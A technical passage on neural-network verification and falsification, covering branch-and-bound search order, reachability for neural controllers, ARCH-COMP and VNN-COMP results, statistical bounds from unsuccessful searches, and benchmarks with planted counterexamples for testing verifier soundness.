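A verifier that keeps splitting may have thousands of unresolved sub-problems, each with its own worst point to replay. If only a few contain counterexamples, the order in which it examines them can make a large difference. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, present a tool called Oliva that gives each sub-problem the score

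λ·(depth/K) + (1 − λ)·(b/b_min).

Here depth is the number of splits so far, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The value b is the relaxation's lower bound on the safety margin, which is negative for an unresolved sub-problem, and b_min is the most negative such bound. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A high score means that the relaxation predicts a severe violation, or that it still predicts a violation after many splits, when it should be more accurate.

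Suppose the network has 512 ReLUs and b_min is −2. A sub-problem with four splits and a bound of −1.8 scores 0.454, while one with eight splits and a bound of −1.5 scores 0.383, so Oliva examines the first one earlier. The number of splits contributes less than 0.01 to either score, so in a large network the bound mostly determines the order until the splitting is very deep.

The greedy version always picks the branch with the higher score. A second version uses simulated annealing, which picks branches at random often at first and less often as the search continues. This helps when the scores are misleading. Repeating the search with another random seed may also reach a counterexample that the first run missed.

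Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 robustness problems for image classifiers. Its greatest speedups were 25 times on MNIST and about 80 times on CIFAR-10. These figures compare Oliva with the same verifier examining sub-problems in the order it created them, and the typical gain was much smaller. The results for the greedy version were:

| Network | Problems | Slowest case | Median speedup | Greatest speedup |
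|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 0.11× | 1.04× | 22× |
| MNIST, four layers | 78 | 0.02× | 1.10× | 6× |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 1.07× | 6.93× | 81× |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 1.01× | 2.80× | 54× |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 0.81× | 2.95× | 68× |

A value below 1 means that Oliva was slower, by a factor of 50 in the worst case. The selection of problems may also have favoured Oliva, because Zhang and colleagues left out those that the baseline could solve without splitting. Within the 1,000-second limit, the greedy version solved 154 of the 173 problems for the base CIFAR-10 network, compared with 42 for the baseline and 58 for α,β-CROWN.

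The gains came mainly from false properties, where finding one counterexample early ends the search. On true properties Oliva took about as long as the baseline, since a verifier has to prove every sub-problem whatever order it follows.

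## Systems in which a neural network controls a physical process

The searches described so far run a network once per sample and check its output. A network that drives a car runs many times, and each output affects its later inputs. The property being checked then usually concerns what the car does over several seconds.

### Why over-approximation error accumulates

Engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of quantities such as positions and speeds. Its dynamics, usually differential equations, describe how the state changes under a control signal u. At fixed intervals, called control periods, the network takes the current state as input and computes a new signal. The signal stays constant until the next interval. This is called sample-and-hold.

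To prove a property of this loop, a verifier over-approximates the states the plant can reach after one period, then uses that set as the network's input set for the next. Any unreachable states it includes in one period enlarge the sets in all later periods.

A one-dimensional example shows how fast this can happen. Let the plant be x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) and the controller u = −x/2, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(−x)/2 − ReLU(x)/2. The real state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the ranges of x and u as if they were independent, so the next state is bounded only between −1.5 and 1.5. The interval grows by half at every step. After ten steps the real state is within 0.001 of zero, but the computed interval runs from −57.7 to 57.7. The property |x| ≤ 2 is true, but this analysis fails to prove it from the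 second step on.

Star sets avoid this loss because the state and the control signal share the same weights. They have a different problem, which Tran and colleagues describe for NNV. With the exact method, the number of stars grows with every period. The approximate method replaces all the stars with a single box after each step, which discards any relation between variables such as position and speed. If the dynamics rotate a square of states by 45 degrees per step, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long after one step and 32 times as long after ten.

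The same thing happens on realistic systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, describes a spacecraft-docking problem from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying physical systems with software controllers. Simulations by the tool CORA looked stable, but its over-approximation "explodes over time". The report also suggests that frequent control steps make another benchmark, balancing a pole on a cart, hard. The controller in that benchmark acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, for a total of 500 steps.

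### Simulating the loop

A simulation follows one trajectory at a time, so it has no set to inflate:

1. Draw an initial state from the allowed set, along with any disturbances, such as wind or another driver's braking.
2. Run the network on the current state and hold its output as the control signal.
3. Integrate the dynamics numerically to the end of the control period, usually in several smaller steps.
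4. Check the property at every one of those steps, and stop if it fails.
5. Return to step 2 until the time horizon ends.
6. After a violation, save the initial state, the disturbances, the integration method and the step size.

In these systems, each sample is a whole trajectory, and p is the probability that a random trajectory violates the property. The success formula still applies, but each sample takes more computation. With a control period of 0.1 seconds and a horizon of five seconds, a trajectory needs 50 runs of the network. At p = 0.001, a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation therefore takes about 3,000 trajectories, or 150,000 network runs, plus the computation needed to integrate the system's dynamics.

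Disturbances can make the search much harder. A constant wind adds one random input, but a wind that changes every period adds 50. If the search draws those 50 values independently, they mostly cancel, and the wind rarely pushes the same way for long. A common remedy is to draw the disturbance at a few evenly spaced times and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this scheme for competition benchmarks. Interpolation makes sustained pushes more likely but leaves out disturbances that change faster than the chosen spacing.

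Local search and splitting also need a margin for the whole trajectory. This is the margin at the worst moment if a condition must always hold, or at the best moment if the system only has to reach a target before a deadline. Many tools use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions over time, to express such properties. STL's standard score, called robustness, has the opposite sign to the margin, so negative robustness means a violation.

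### NNV's cruise-control study

In the study by Tran and colleagues, a car under network control (the "ego" car) follows a lead car whose driver suddenly brakes. The network has five layers of 20 ReLUs and sets the ego car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego,

where v_ego is the ego car's speed, distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

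The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 92 metres and the ego car between 30 and 31 metres. The ego car's initial speed is between 30 and 30.5 m/s, both accelerations are initially zero, and the lead driver's braking command is −5 m/s². The initial gap is therefore 59 to 62 metres and the required distance is 52 to 52.7 metres, which leaves 6.3 to 10 metres to spare. Tran and colleagues specify lead-car speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, but their results cover only 24 to 30 m/s, in six ranges.

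One model of the plant is linear, ignores friction and advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The other is continuous and nonlinear, and adds a small friction term proportional to the square of the speed. For each range that the over-approximation could not prove safe, NNV ran its usual fallback of random simulation, here with 1,000 trajectories.

| Lead car's initial speed | Linear plant | Time | Nonlinear plant | Time |
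|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | safe | 9.6 s | unsafe | 347 s |
| 28–29 | safe | 9.5 s | unsafe | 278 s |
| 27–28 | safe | 9.8 s | unsafe | 290 s |
| 26–27 | unsafe | 17.8 s | unsafe | 316 s |
| 25–26 | unsafe | 19.2 s | unsafe | 306 s |
| 24–25 | unsafe | 18.1 s | unsafe | 372 s |

The over-approximation was inconclusive in nine cases, and the random search found a real violation in all nine. That share is much higher than any search could have reached on ACAS Xu property 3. Tran and colleagues do not give the number of violating trajectories, but violations were probably not rare. If only one trajectory in a thousand had violated the property in each case, the chance of finding a violation in all nine would have been under 2 per cent.

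The linear analysis took 84 seconds in total and the nonlinear one about 1,907, or 22.7 times as long. On the linear plant, the unsafe ranges took about nine seconds longer than the safe ones. If the simulations account for this difference, each trajectory took about nine milliseconds.

Tran and colleagues call the nonlinear results surprising and attribute them to friction, since they had trained the network on the linear model. But the friction term is very small. At 30 m/s it slows a car by about 0.045 m/s², which shifts its position by roughly half a metre in five seconds, and it acts on both cars. Either the linear system had very little distance to spare even at 29–30 m/s, or something else contributed, such as the network's response to the small change or another difference between the two set-ups.

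### Errors that only trajectories have

A numerical integrator makes a small error at every step, and these errors can add up to a false violation. For example, if a frictionless oscillator has position x and velocity v, where x changes at rate v and v at rate −x, then √(x² + v²) should stay constant. Forward Euler integration, the simplest method, multiplies it by √(1 + h²) at each step of length h. Over five seconds, it grows by 28 per cent with h = 0.1 and by 2.5 per cent with h = 0.01. Starting from x = 1 and v = 0, the coarser simulation violates the property |x| ≤ 1.1 after about three seconds, although the real oscillator never does. Repeating a violating run with a smaller step or a better integrator is a quick way to catch such errors.

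A validated simulation can confirm that a violation is real for the model by running the over-approximation from the single violating initial state. The computed set stays narrow and is certain to contain the exact trajectory, so the violation is confirmed if the whole set lies in the forbidden region at some moment. CORA checks its violating runs this way, and the competition tool JuliaReach uses the same kind of set-based run to search for violations.

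A program that checks the property only once per control period can also miss a violation between checks. If a quantity's second derivative never exceeds *a* in absolute value, then between two checks *h* seconds apart the quantity can fall at most *a*·*h*²/8 below the lower of the two checked values. For a gap between cars with a relative acceleration of up to 10 m/s², this bound is 1.25 centimetres at *h* = 0.1 and 1.25 metres at *h* = 1. When the system has to reach a target, the program can also report a violation that did not occur, because the trajectory may pass through the target between two checks.

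A simulation can be correct and still model the wrong system. One competition tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its control signal continuously instead of holding it constant for each control period (sample-and-hold). On a benchmark where the controller must bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second, immrax found a violation, while three other tools proved the property under sample-and-hold. These results do not conflict, because they concern different systems. Finding out how a physical device behaves requires replaying the violating trajectory on a more detailed simulator or on the device itself. A proof for the model needs the same caution, as the cruise-control results show.

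### Results from ARCH-COMP

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest for neural network controllers, in which five tools, including NNV, attempted 12 benchmarks. All but NNV attempted the same benchmarks again in 2026, and Sasaki and colleagues report that these tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged. The table counts the 2026 verdicts of the three tools that used sample-and-hold. Some benchmarks contain several instances, and the tools did not all attempt the same ones.

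| Tool | Search for violations | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | random simulations before any proof attempt, then validation of a violating run | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | random simulations | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | validated run from a chosen initial state | 11 | 4 | 2 |

(One of CORA's proofs, for the pole on a cart, covers an initial set with each side cut to 40 per cent of its length.)

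The tools found the violations in three benchmarks, each in less than seven seconds. Two of the benchmarks fail at a corner of the initial set. JuliaReach started a simplified aeroplane with every variable at its highest value, and the aeroplane left its safe region within seven control periods. Starting from the highest values also produced a violation within 18 periods for one of two controllers for a double pendulum. CROWN-Reach's counterexample for that pendulum is the same corner, with all four variables at 1.3.

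The third benchmark, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can choose among several accelerations that comply with each advisory, and a simulation has to pick one every second. CORA and CROWN-Reach analyzed two strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the worst one. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, both tools proved the property for the middle choice and found a violation for the worst. A proof or search that fixes the pilot's choices therefore gives little information about pilots who choose differently.

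The five unknown verdicts seem to result from loose over-approximations rather than missed violations. CORA could not decide the other double-pendulum controller, but CROWN-Reach proved its property after splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it with 72. JuliaReach could not decide a quadrotor benchmark that the other two tools proved. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour to do so. Neither tool that attempted spacecraft docking could decide it. JuliaReach could prove it only after halving the range of initial velocities, but simulations suggest that the controller is also correct on the full set.

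All four tools proved the competition's version of the cruise-control property, with friction, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. These times are not directly comparable with those from NNV's scenario because the competition's is milder. The lead car brakes at 2 m/s², and the cars start at least 26 metres farther apart than the safe distance.

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for tools that search for violations but don't prove their absence. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, each tool gets ten independent runs per property, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. In 1,500 simulations, uniform sampling has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation if each simulation has at least a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one. The category includes a few neural controllers, one of which keeps a magnet levitating. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt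 Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses the magnet system to test a search method that first learns the system's dynamics from data.

### Using reachability to direct the search

Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, combine over-approximation and simulation for systems with the roles reversed. Here the controller is ordinary code with if-else branches, and a neural network models the plant. If the code has k branches and runs H times, it can follow up to kᴴ sequences of branches. Their engine controller has four branches, which gives about a million sequences over ten steps. The tool narrows these down as follows:

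1. Compute the range of control signals that each branch can produce.
2. Build a tree in which each level chooses the branch for one time step.
3. For each partial sequence, over-approximate the plant's future states and the resulting robustness.
4. Discard the partial sequence and all its continuations if the lowest possible robustness is positive, because no trajectory there can violate the property.
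5. Run S-TaLiRo, an optimisation-based search tool, on the sequences that remain undecided.

This approach samples trajectories only where the proof is unfinished. Discarding a sequence is safe only if the user has a correct bound on the difference between the network and the real plant. Tsujio and colleagues assume that this bound is given.

The method also depends on a tight over-approximation. Instead of ReLUs, the networks use Bernstein polynomials, whose smallest and largest coefficients bound their values. On a water-tank model with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the computed set was 150 per cent larger than the box around ten million sampled outputs. For a ReLU network of the same shape it was almost 22,000 per cent larger. (For the largest engine network, the text of the paper gives an excess of 19 per cent, but the volumes in its table give 1,901 per cent.)

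Tsujio and colleagues gave each tool three hours to find as many violating branch sequences as possible. S-TaLiRo alone and a version of RampoNN with ReLU networks both timed out without finding any deep in the tree. An earlier tool that refined the tree without neural networks finished but found fewer violations than RampoNN, the only tool to find the deepest violations in the engine. Tsujio and colleagues claim an acceleration of up to 98.27 per cent in the abstract. If this means a reduction in running time, it is a speedup of about 58 times, but they do not state the baseline. The test also favours pruning because the tools had to search every sequence, so someone who needs only one counterexample may gain much less.

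### Searching a learned surrogate

When each simulation is slow, one can train a fast approximation of the system, called a surrogate, and search it for violations. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents a tool called FlexiFal that implements two versions of this idea.

The neural version simulates random trajectories and trains a surrogate network to predict the state from the initial state, the inputs and the time. It then searches this network for counterexamples with PGD or a complete verifier and replays each one on the real simulator. Counterexamples from a surrogate can be spurious, as they can with an over-approximation, so the tool excludes any that fail in the replay and searches again.

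The other version trains a decision tree to predict a trajectory's robustness. The tree splits its inputs at thresholds, so each leaf corresponds to a box of initial states and inputs. The tool picks the boxes with negative predicted robustness, or the box with the prediction closest to zero if none are negative, and simulates trajectories from random points in them. If all the trajectories satisfy the property, the tool adds them to the training data and builds a new tree.

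Kundu and colleagues tested both versions on 37 problems, with ten runs each. The tree found violations in 33 and the network in 14, but the network could attempt only 24 because it handles only properties that forbid a region of states. The clearest gain over random simulation was on a problem in which a line of cars must not collide. None of 2,000 random trajectories violated the property, but both versions found a collision in all ten runs. The tree took about 1.5 seconds, including the simulations for its training data. The network took half a second to search with PGD, after half an hour of training that doesn't need to be repeated for later searches.

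On easier problems, the surrogate adds work. About 9 per cent of random trajectories violated one property of an automatic transmission, so uniform sampling would need 11 simulations on average to find a violation. The tree version needed 58 simulations because it has to collect training data first. Even on a hard navigation problem, collecting this data took 133 of the 148 seconds.

The tree version usually needed more simulations than the other search tools, whose figures Kundu and colleagues took from the 2024 competition report. But on one fuel-control property it found a violation in every run, after 21 simulations on average, while the other tools found none. A gap that large may mean that the set-ups differed, for example in the range of inputs they allowed. Kundu and colleagues do not describe any of their test systems as having a neural controller. FlexiFal needs only simulated trajectories,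 so it could run on such a system unchanged, but its success rate there is unknown.

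## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a random search finds no counterexample, the verdict stays "unknown". The search still provides some evidence that the property holds, because it would probably have found a violation if violations were common. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of samples, how the program drew them, and how likely the property was to be false before the search.

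### An upper bound on the violation rate

Suppose N independent samples include no violation. If the violation rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is very small when p is large. The usual cut-off is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

This is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 1,000 samples it is 0.299 per cent, so the user can state with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.3 per cent.

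| Samples without a hit | Upper bound on p, 95% confidence | Upper bound on p, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.459% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0460% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.00046% |

The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true violation rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 in 100 such searches would find nothing. It is not the probability that the property is true, and no number of samples brings the bound down to zero. In the two-input example with T = 1.998, 0.05 per cent of inputs violate the property. About 61 per cent of 1,000-sample searches still find no violation, and the 0.3 per cent bound they give is correct even though the property is false.

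Even a low bound can allow many violations. If a network makes a million decisions a day on inputs from the sampled distribution, a rate of 0.3 per cent means about 3,000 violations a day. Lowering the bound to one violation a day requires about three million samples with no violations found.

A user can extend the search at any time without weakening the guarantee. The reported bound can be false only after enough misses to make (1 − p)ᴺ smaller than 0.05, and fewer than 5 per cent of searches reach that many misses without a hit, whatever the user's reason for stopping. The guarantee breaks if the user discards a run that produced a hit and starts again with a new seed. It also breaks if the user ignores hits that failed on replay, because they still count as hits until someone has explained them.

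Testing many properties also increases the chance that at least one bound is false. To have 95 per cent confidence in the bounds for 45 networks at once, the user can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/45. With 1,000 samples per network, each bound rises from 0.30 to 0.68 per cent.

### Where the bound does not apply

The bound holds only for the distribution that the program sampled. In the two-input example with T = 1.98, drawing inputs from the normal distribution around the centre gives a violation rate of about 0.005 per cent, so 1,000 samples find no violations 95 per cent of the time. The resulting bound of 0.3 per cent is correct for that distribution but wrong for uniform inputs, where the true rate is 0.5 per cent.

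If sampling corners finds no violation, the bound applies only to corners, and violations may still be common in the interior. The bound also gives no protection against someone who chooses inputs to cause a failure.

The formula also fails for adaptive searches, because each point depends on the earlier ones. A local search that makes ten random starts and runs the network 100 times from each has used 1,000 runs but only ten independent trials. If all ten find no violation, the formula with N = 10 gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the probability that one start leads to a violation. The same bound applies to the violation rate p, since a start that already violates the property counts as a success. This is much weaker than the 0.3 per cent bound from 1,000 independent samples. An adaptive search may therefore be far better at finding violations but give a weaker bound when it finds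 nothing. Users who want both an adaptive search and a tighter bound can run a separate batch of independent samples.

Samples from hit-and-run are correlated, so N of them usually support a weaker bound than N independent ones. The formula does not apply to an ordinary Sobol sequence, because its points are fixed and repeating the search would give the same result.

### How likely the property is to be false

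To get a probability that the property is false, the user needs a starting estimate, q. If a false property would have violation rate p, the probability that the property is false after N misses is, by Bayes' rule,

q·(1 − p)ᴺ / (q·(1 − p)ᴺ + 1 − q).

Of the properties the approximate star method left undecided for ACAS Xu property 3, a share q = 3/16, or 18.75 per cent, were false.

| Violation rate if the property is false | Chance of 1,000 misses | Probability false after 1,000 misses | After 100,000 misses |
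|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 36.8% | 7.8% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 17.3% | 0.001% |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 18.6% | 7.8% |

If a false property would have a violation rate of 0.001, then 1,000 random simulations that find no violation lower the probability that the property is false from about 19 to 8 per cent. If the rate would be 0.00001, the same search barely changes that probability.

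In practice p is unknown. Suppose the four rates in the table are equally likely for a false property. After 1,000 misses, the property has an 11.5 per cent chance of being false, and if it is false, there is an 84 per cent chance that its rate is one of the two lowest. Taking a hundred times as many samples without finding a violation would lower the chance that the property is false only to 2.1 per cent. Random sampling becomes less useful as it continues because any violations that remain are likely to be rarer and so harder to find.

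The starting estimate matters too, and it varies between problems. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded proofs of all 194 properties in a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming. In another benchmark, which asked whether ACAS Xu outputs rise or fall steadily with an input, all 50 properties were false. Someone who starts at 50 per cent instead of 3/16 would still put the probability of a false property at 27 per cent after 1,000 misses, if random samples of a false property found a counterexample at a rate of 0.001.

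### SobolBox and the "proved" verdict

SobolBox, a competition tool by Sarthak Das, reports "proved" after some of its unsuccessful searches. The 2025 version worked as follows:

1. Run the network on a Sobol sequence of inputs.
2. Start a local optimiser from the most extreme outputs to find the lowest and highest value of each output.
3. Treat these values as bounds, and use a theorem prover to check whether any output within them would violate the property.
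4. Report a violation if there is a counterexample, "proved" if the bounds exclude a violation, and "unknown" otherwise.

The network can produce every output that this search finds, so the bounds under-approximate its output range. If the optimiser misses a narrow peak, the upper bound lies below the peak and the tool may "prove" a false property. The tool's description in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

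The table shows where SobolBox's incorrect results in 2025 came from, 55 under the exact rule and 437 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Incorrect, exact rule | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 30 | 21 | 403 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 33 | 33 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1 | 1 |

(These counts include claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so some of the 33 on SAT ReLU may not be false proofs.)

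The whole increase came from safeNLP, a set of 1,080 properties of small networks that classify sentences. Under the exact rule, SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs there, and the verifier α,β-CROWN for 647 violations. These total 1,442, so at least 362 properties counted as both proved and violated. SobolBox was almost certainly wrong, since three other tools each found between 644 and 647 violations there. With the tolerance, 382 of its 795 proofs (48 per cent) counted as errors.

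The exact rule therefore hid hundreds of wrong answers. This is probably because searches often end on the edge of the input box, where rounding can push a saved counterexample just outside it.

SobolBox's other 327 proofs, on six benchmarks, counted as correct under both rules. Many of the properties were true, which makes this result less impressive. For example, 107 of the proofs were on the database and video-streaming networks, where α,β-CROWN proved every property, so a program that always answered "proved" without running the network would also have made no mistakes.

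In 2026 the number of incorrect results fell to 2. The new counterexample rule may have helped, since a counterexample that works only within the tolerance no longer counts against another tool's proof. But the rule cannot explain most of the drop. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the properties, while SobolBox received no credit for any proof. SobolBox must have almost stopped reporting "proved" on this benchmark, because if it had done so as often as before, many of those verdicts would have been correct and earned points.

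The tool itself had changed. According to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it now checks the Sobol samples for violations before optimising, adds a global search, and looks for counterexamples around the best points it finds. For networks with binary inputs and outputs, it has a separate mode that never reports "proved". This mode probably explains the improvement on SAT ReLU, where the tool found 49 of the 50 violations, up from 10 in 2025, and made no errors. The reason for the change on safeNLP is less clear, but the longer search may have exceeded the benchmark's limit of 20 seconds per property.

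Both remaining errors were on a set of 21 properties of image-generating networks. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these, found violations of 12, and left one undecided. SobolBox received credit for 9 proofs, so at least one was for a property that α,β-CROWN could not prove. The competition counts such a verdict as correct unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. SobolBox gave that verdict only because it found no counterexample, and it received the points because no other tool supplied a valid one.

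### Counterexamples planted to escape a search

The competition has the same difficulty with tools that do attempt a proof. In 2026, ACT received credit for proving all 200 robustness properties of two vision transformers, a type of image network, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which PGD could find one. The results therefore cannot show whether all 200 proofs are correct. In 2023, the verifier Marabou also reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark, but those proofs later turned out to be unsound.

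Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe that case in *SoundnessBench*. As a remedy, they propose building networks whose properties are false by design but whose counterexamples are very hard to find. A verifier that "proves" such a property must have a bug.

The networks are small classifiers with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and two possible labels. For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with random labels and drew a box around each that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction. The property to verify is that every point in the box gets the same label as its centre. In each of ten boxes, they picked one point to become a counterexample. Each of its coordinates differs from the centre's by at least 98 per cent of the maximum, in a random direction, so the point lies close to a corner.

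They then trained the network for 5,000 rounds with two objectives that pull against each other:

- At each planted point, the wrong label should win by a margin of 0.01. Once it does, this part of the training stops pushing.
- Everywhere else in all 20 boxes, the correct label should win. In each round, PGD searches for violations, and the training corrects the network at the points PGD reaches.

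The small margin matters because a standard training loss would keep widening the gap at the planted point and make it easier to find. Across four kinds of network, Zhou and colleagues found that an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples stayed hidden with the small margin, compared with 0 to 1.2 with the standard loss.

Training for the second objective must also include older points from PGD, because correcting the network only at the newest ones can undo earlier corrections elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the points from the last 300 rounds. When they kept points from only the last 10 rounds, no counterexample stayed hidden.

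After training, they attacked every box with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several search methods. They discarded any planted property that either attack falsified, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, spread over 25 of the 26 networks.

The attacks also found nothing in the 260 boxes without planted counterexamples, so they gave the same result for 206 properties that are certainly false and 260 others, some of which are probably true. When PGD finds nothing in 1,000 restarts, the formula for zero hits correctly shows that a single restart succeeds less than 0.3 per cent of the time, but this is also the case for the 206 false properties.

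The planted points are hard to find partly because they lie very close to inputs with the correct label. In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues estimated how much every coordinate would have to change before the label became correct. The averages were 0.00026 in a network with 25 inputs and 0.00073 in one with 75. The box for the 25-input network is 1 unit long on each side, so a violating region shaped like a cube and extending 0.00026 in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of it. Uniform sampling would have no realistic chance of hitting a region close to that size. This is only an illustration, because the real region may extend much farther in some directions.

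### The bugs that the planted counterexamples exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 false properties, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Three wrongly reported that they had proved some of the properties.

| Verifier | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | up to 10, on networks with average pooling | error in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | up to 10, on the same networks | the same error |
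| Marabou, 2023 version | 29, on two vision transformers and one network with tanh functions | unknown, possibly the link to an external solver |
| PyRAT | none | – |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none | – |

The first two verifiers both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its average, was written for patches that don't overlap. When patches did overlap, it returned wrong bounds without a warning, an error the developers have since fixed. Verifiers that share code can share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, even when a strong search has also found no counterexample.

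A verifier can pass this test and still be unsound, because the benchmark reliably detects only large errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see when the benchmark would detect the errors. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when the tools skipped 38 to 45 per cent of their sub-problems or shrank their bounds by 26 to 50 per cent. A verifier that skipped a third of its sub-problems would probably have passed on all four.

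The 2025 competition included a version with 50 properties, all false. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 violations. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly claimed to have proved 12 properties, and CORA wrongly claimed to have proved 18. Under the exact rule, the organisers gave both tools full credit for these 30 claims, although the benchmark's description states that every property is false. With the tolerance, all 30 counted as errors. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using known answers to judge such cases in future.

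The 2026 version had 60 properties, some of them true. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations. SuperSimple, which searches only with PGD, found none. The benchmark's designers planted counterexamples that are difficult for PGD to find, so the result does not show how often PGD misses violations in ordinary networks.

### Probabilistic guarantees from samples

Several methods turn samples without violations into a formal statement about most inputs. ε-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, looks for parts of the input set in which the property holds:

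1. Rewrite the network so that it has one output, which is negative when the input violates the property.
2. Draw n random points from the current box and record the smallest and largest output.
3. Label the box safe if the smallest output is at least zero, and unsafe if the largest is negative.
4. Otherwise, split the box and repeat on each half, down to a minimum size ε.

Part of a region labelled "safe" may still be unsafe. The method relies on Wilks's result, which guarantees with confidence α that at least a fraction R of the box has outputs no lower than the smallest sampled one, where 1 − Rⁿ = α and n is the number of samples. With n = 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, R is 99.7 per cent, which matches the bound for zero hits. In a toy example, Marzari and colleagues conclude that a region is "completely safe" from two samples with outputs of 5 and 8, but at 95 per cent confidence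 two samples guarantee only that at least 22 per cent of the region is safe.

ε-ProVe returns a list of boxes within the input set where violations are rare, whereas a plain search gives one figure for the whole set. The confidence applies to each box separately, so claiming with 95 per cent confidence that violations are rare in all of 100 boxes takes about 2,540 samples per box instead of 1,000.

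Conformal inference, a statistical method for predicting the range of new observations, gives a closely related guarantee. The user draws m calibration samples and gives each a score, such as how far the network's output lies from an expected value. The largest score defines a set of outputs, which contains every output that scores no higher. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the samples, its output falls inside this set with probability at least m/(m + 1), or 99.9 per cent for m = 1,000.

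That probability is an average over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn, and an unlucky draw gives lower coverage. For one particular draw, the user can be 95 per cent confident that the set covers at least 99.7 per cent of new inputs, which is the same figure as before. Conformal inference can also use a score below the largest one, which gives a smaller set that covers fewer inputs.

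In the two-input example, suppose the largest of 1,000 sampled outputs is 1.996. Conformal inference gives the set of outputs up to 1.996. Averaged over random samples, a set built this way contains the output for a new uniform input with probability at least 99.9 per cent. Every output in this set satisfies the property y ≤ 1.998, but the property is false because some inputs give outputs above 1.998.

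The current version of NNV includes a mode of this kind. Tumlin and colleagues describe it as a complement to sound analysis for networks that are too large for exact methods. It only needs to run the network, so it works with any architecture, and the compute it needs grows with the compute needed for each run. One use is on large networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray.

Samples can also be used in the proof itself. PT-LiRPA, a probabilistic form of linear relaxation, uses samples to estimate the range of values inside the network instead of computing guaranteed bounds. In the two-input example, 1,000 samples typically put x1 + x2 between about −1.9 and 1.9, while the true range is −2 to 2. With the sampled range, the upper line for the ReLU becomes s/2 + 0.95 instead of s/2 + 1. Using this line for both terms lowers the bound on y from 3 to 2.9. But at s = 2 the new line gives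 1.95, which is below the ReLU's output of 2. The relaxation is tighter because it leaves out some possible values, so its result holds only with some probability.

### Reporting the result

These guarantees can all hold for a false property, so they need a separate place in the report.

| Result | What it guarantees | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | no violation | every input in X |
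| N independent samples, no hits | violation rate of at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence | the sampled distribution |
| "Safe" box from ε-ProVe | at least a fraction R of the box is safe, with confidence α | uniform inputs within that box |
| Conformal set inside Y | a new input satisfies the property with at least the stated probability | the calibration distribution |

NNV's results in the 2025 competition show what can happen when this distinction is lost. On a benchmark of 200 robustness properties for colour images, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and no violations under the exact rule, and ranked first. α,β-CROWN proved 100 properties and found 29 violations. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors. NNV's developers said they had included a conformal method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results suggest, but do not prove, that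 NNV used it here. A statement that 99.9 per cent of random perturbations are harmless could be correct for all 19 properties, but the competition has no verdict for such a statement, and reporting the properties as proved is wrong.

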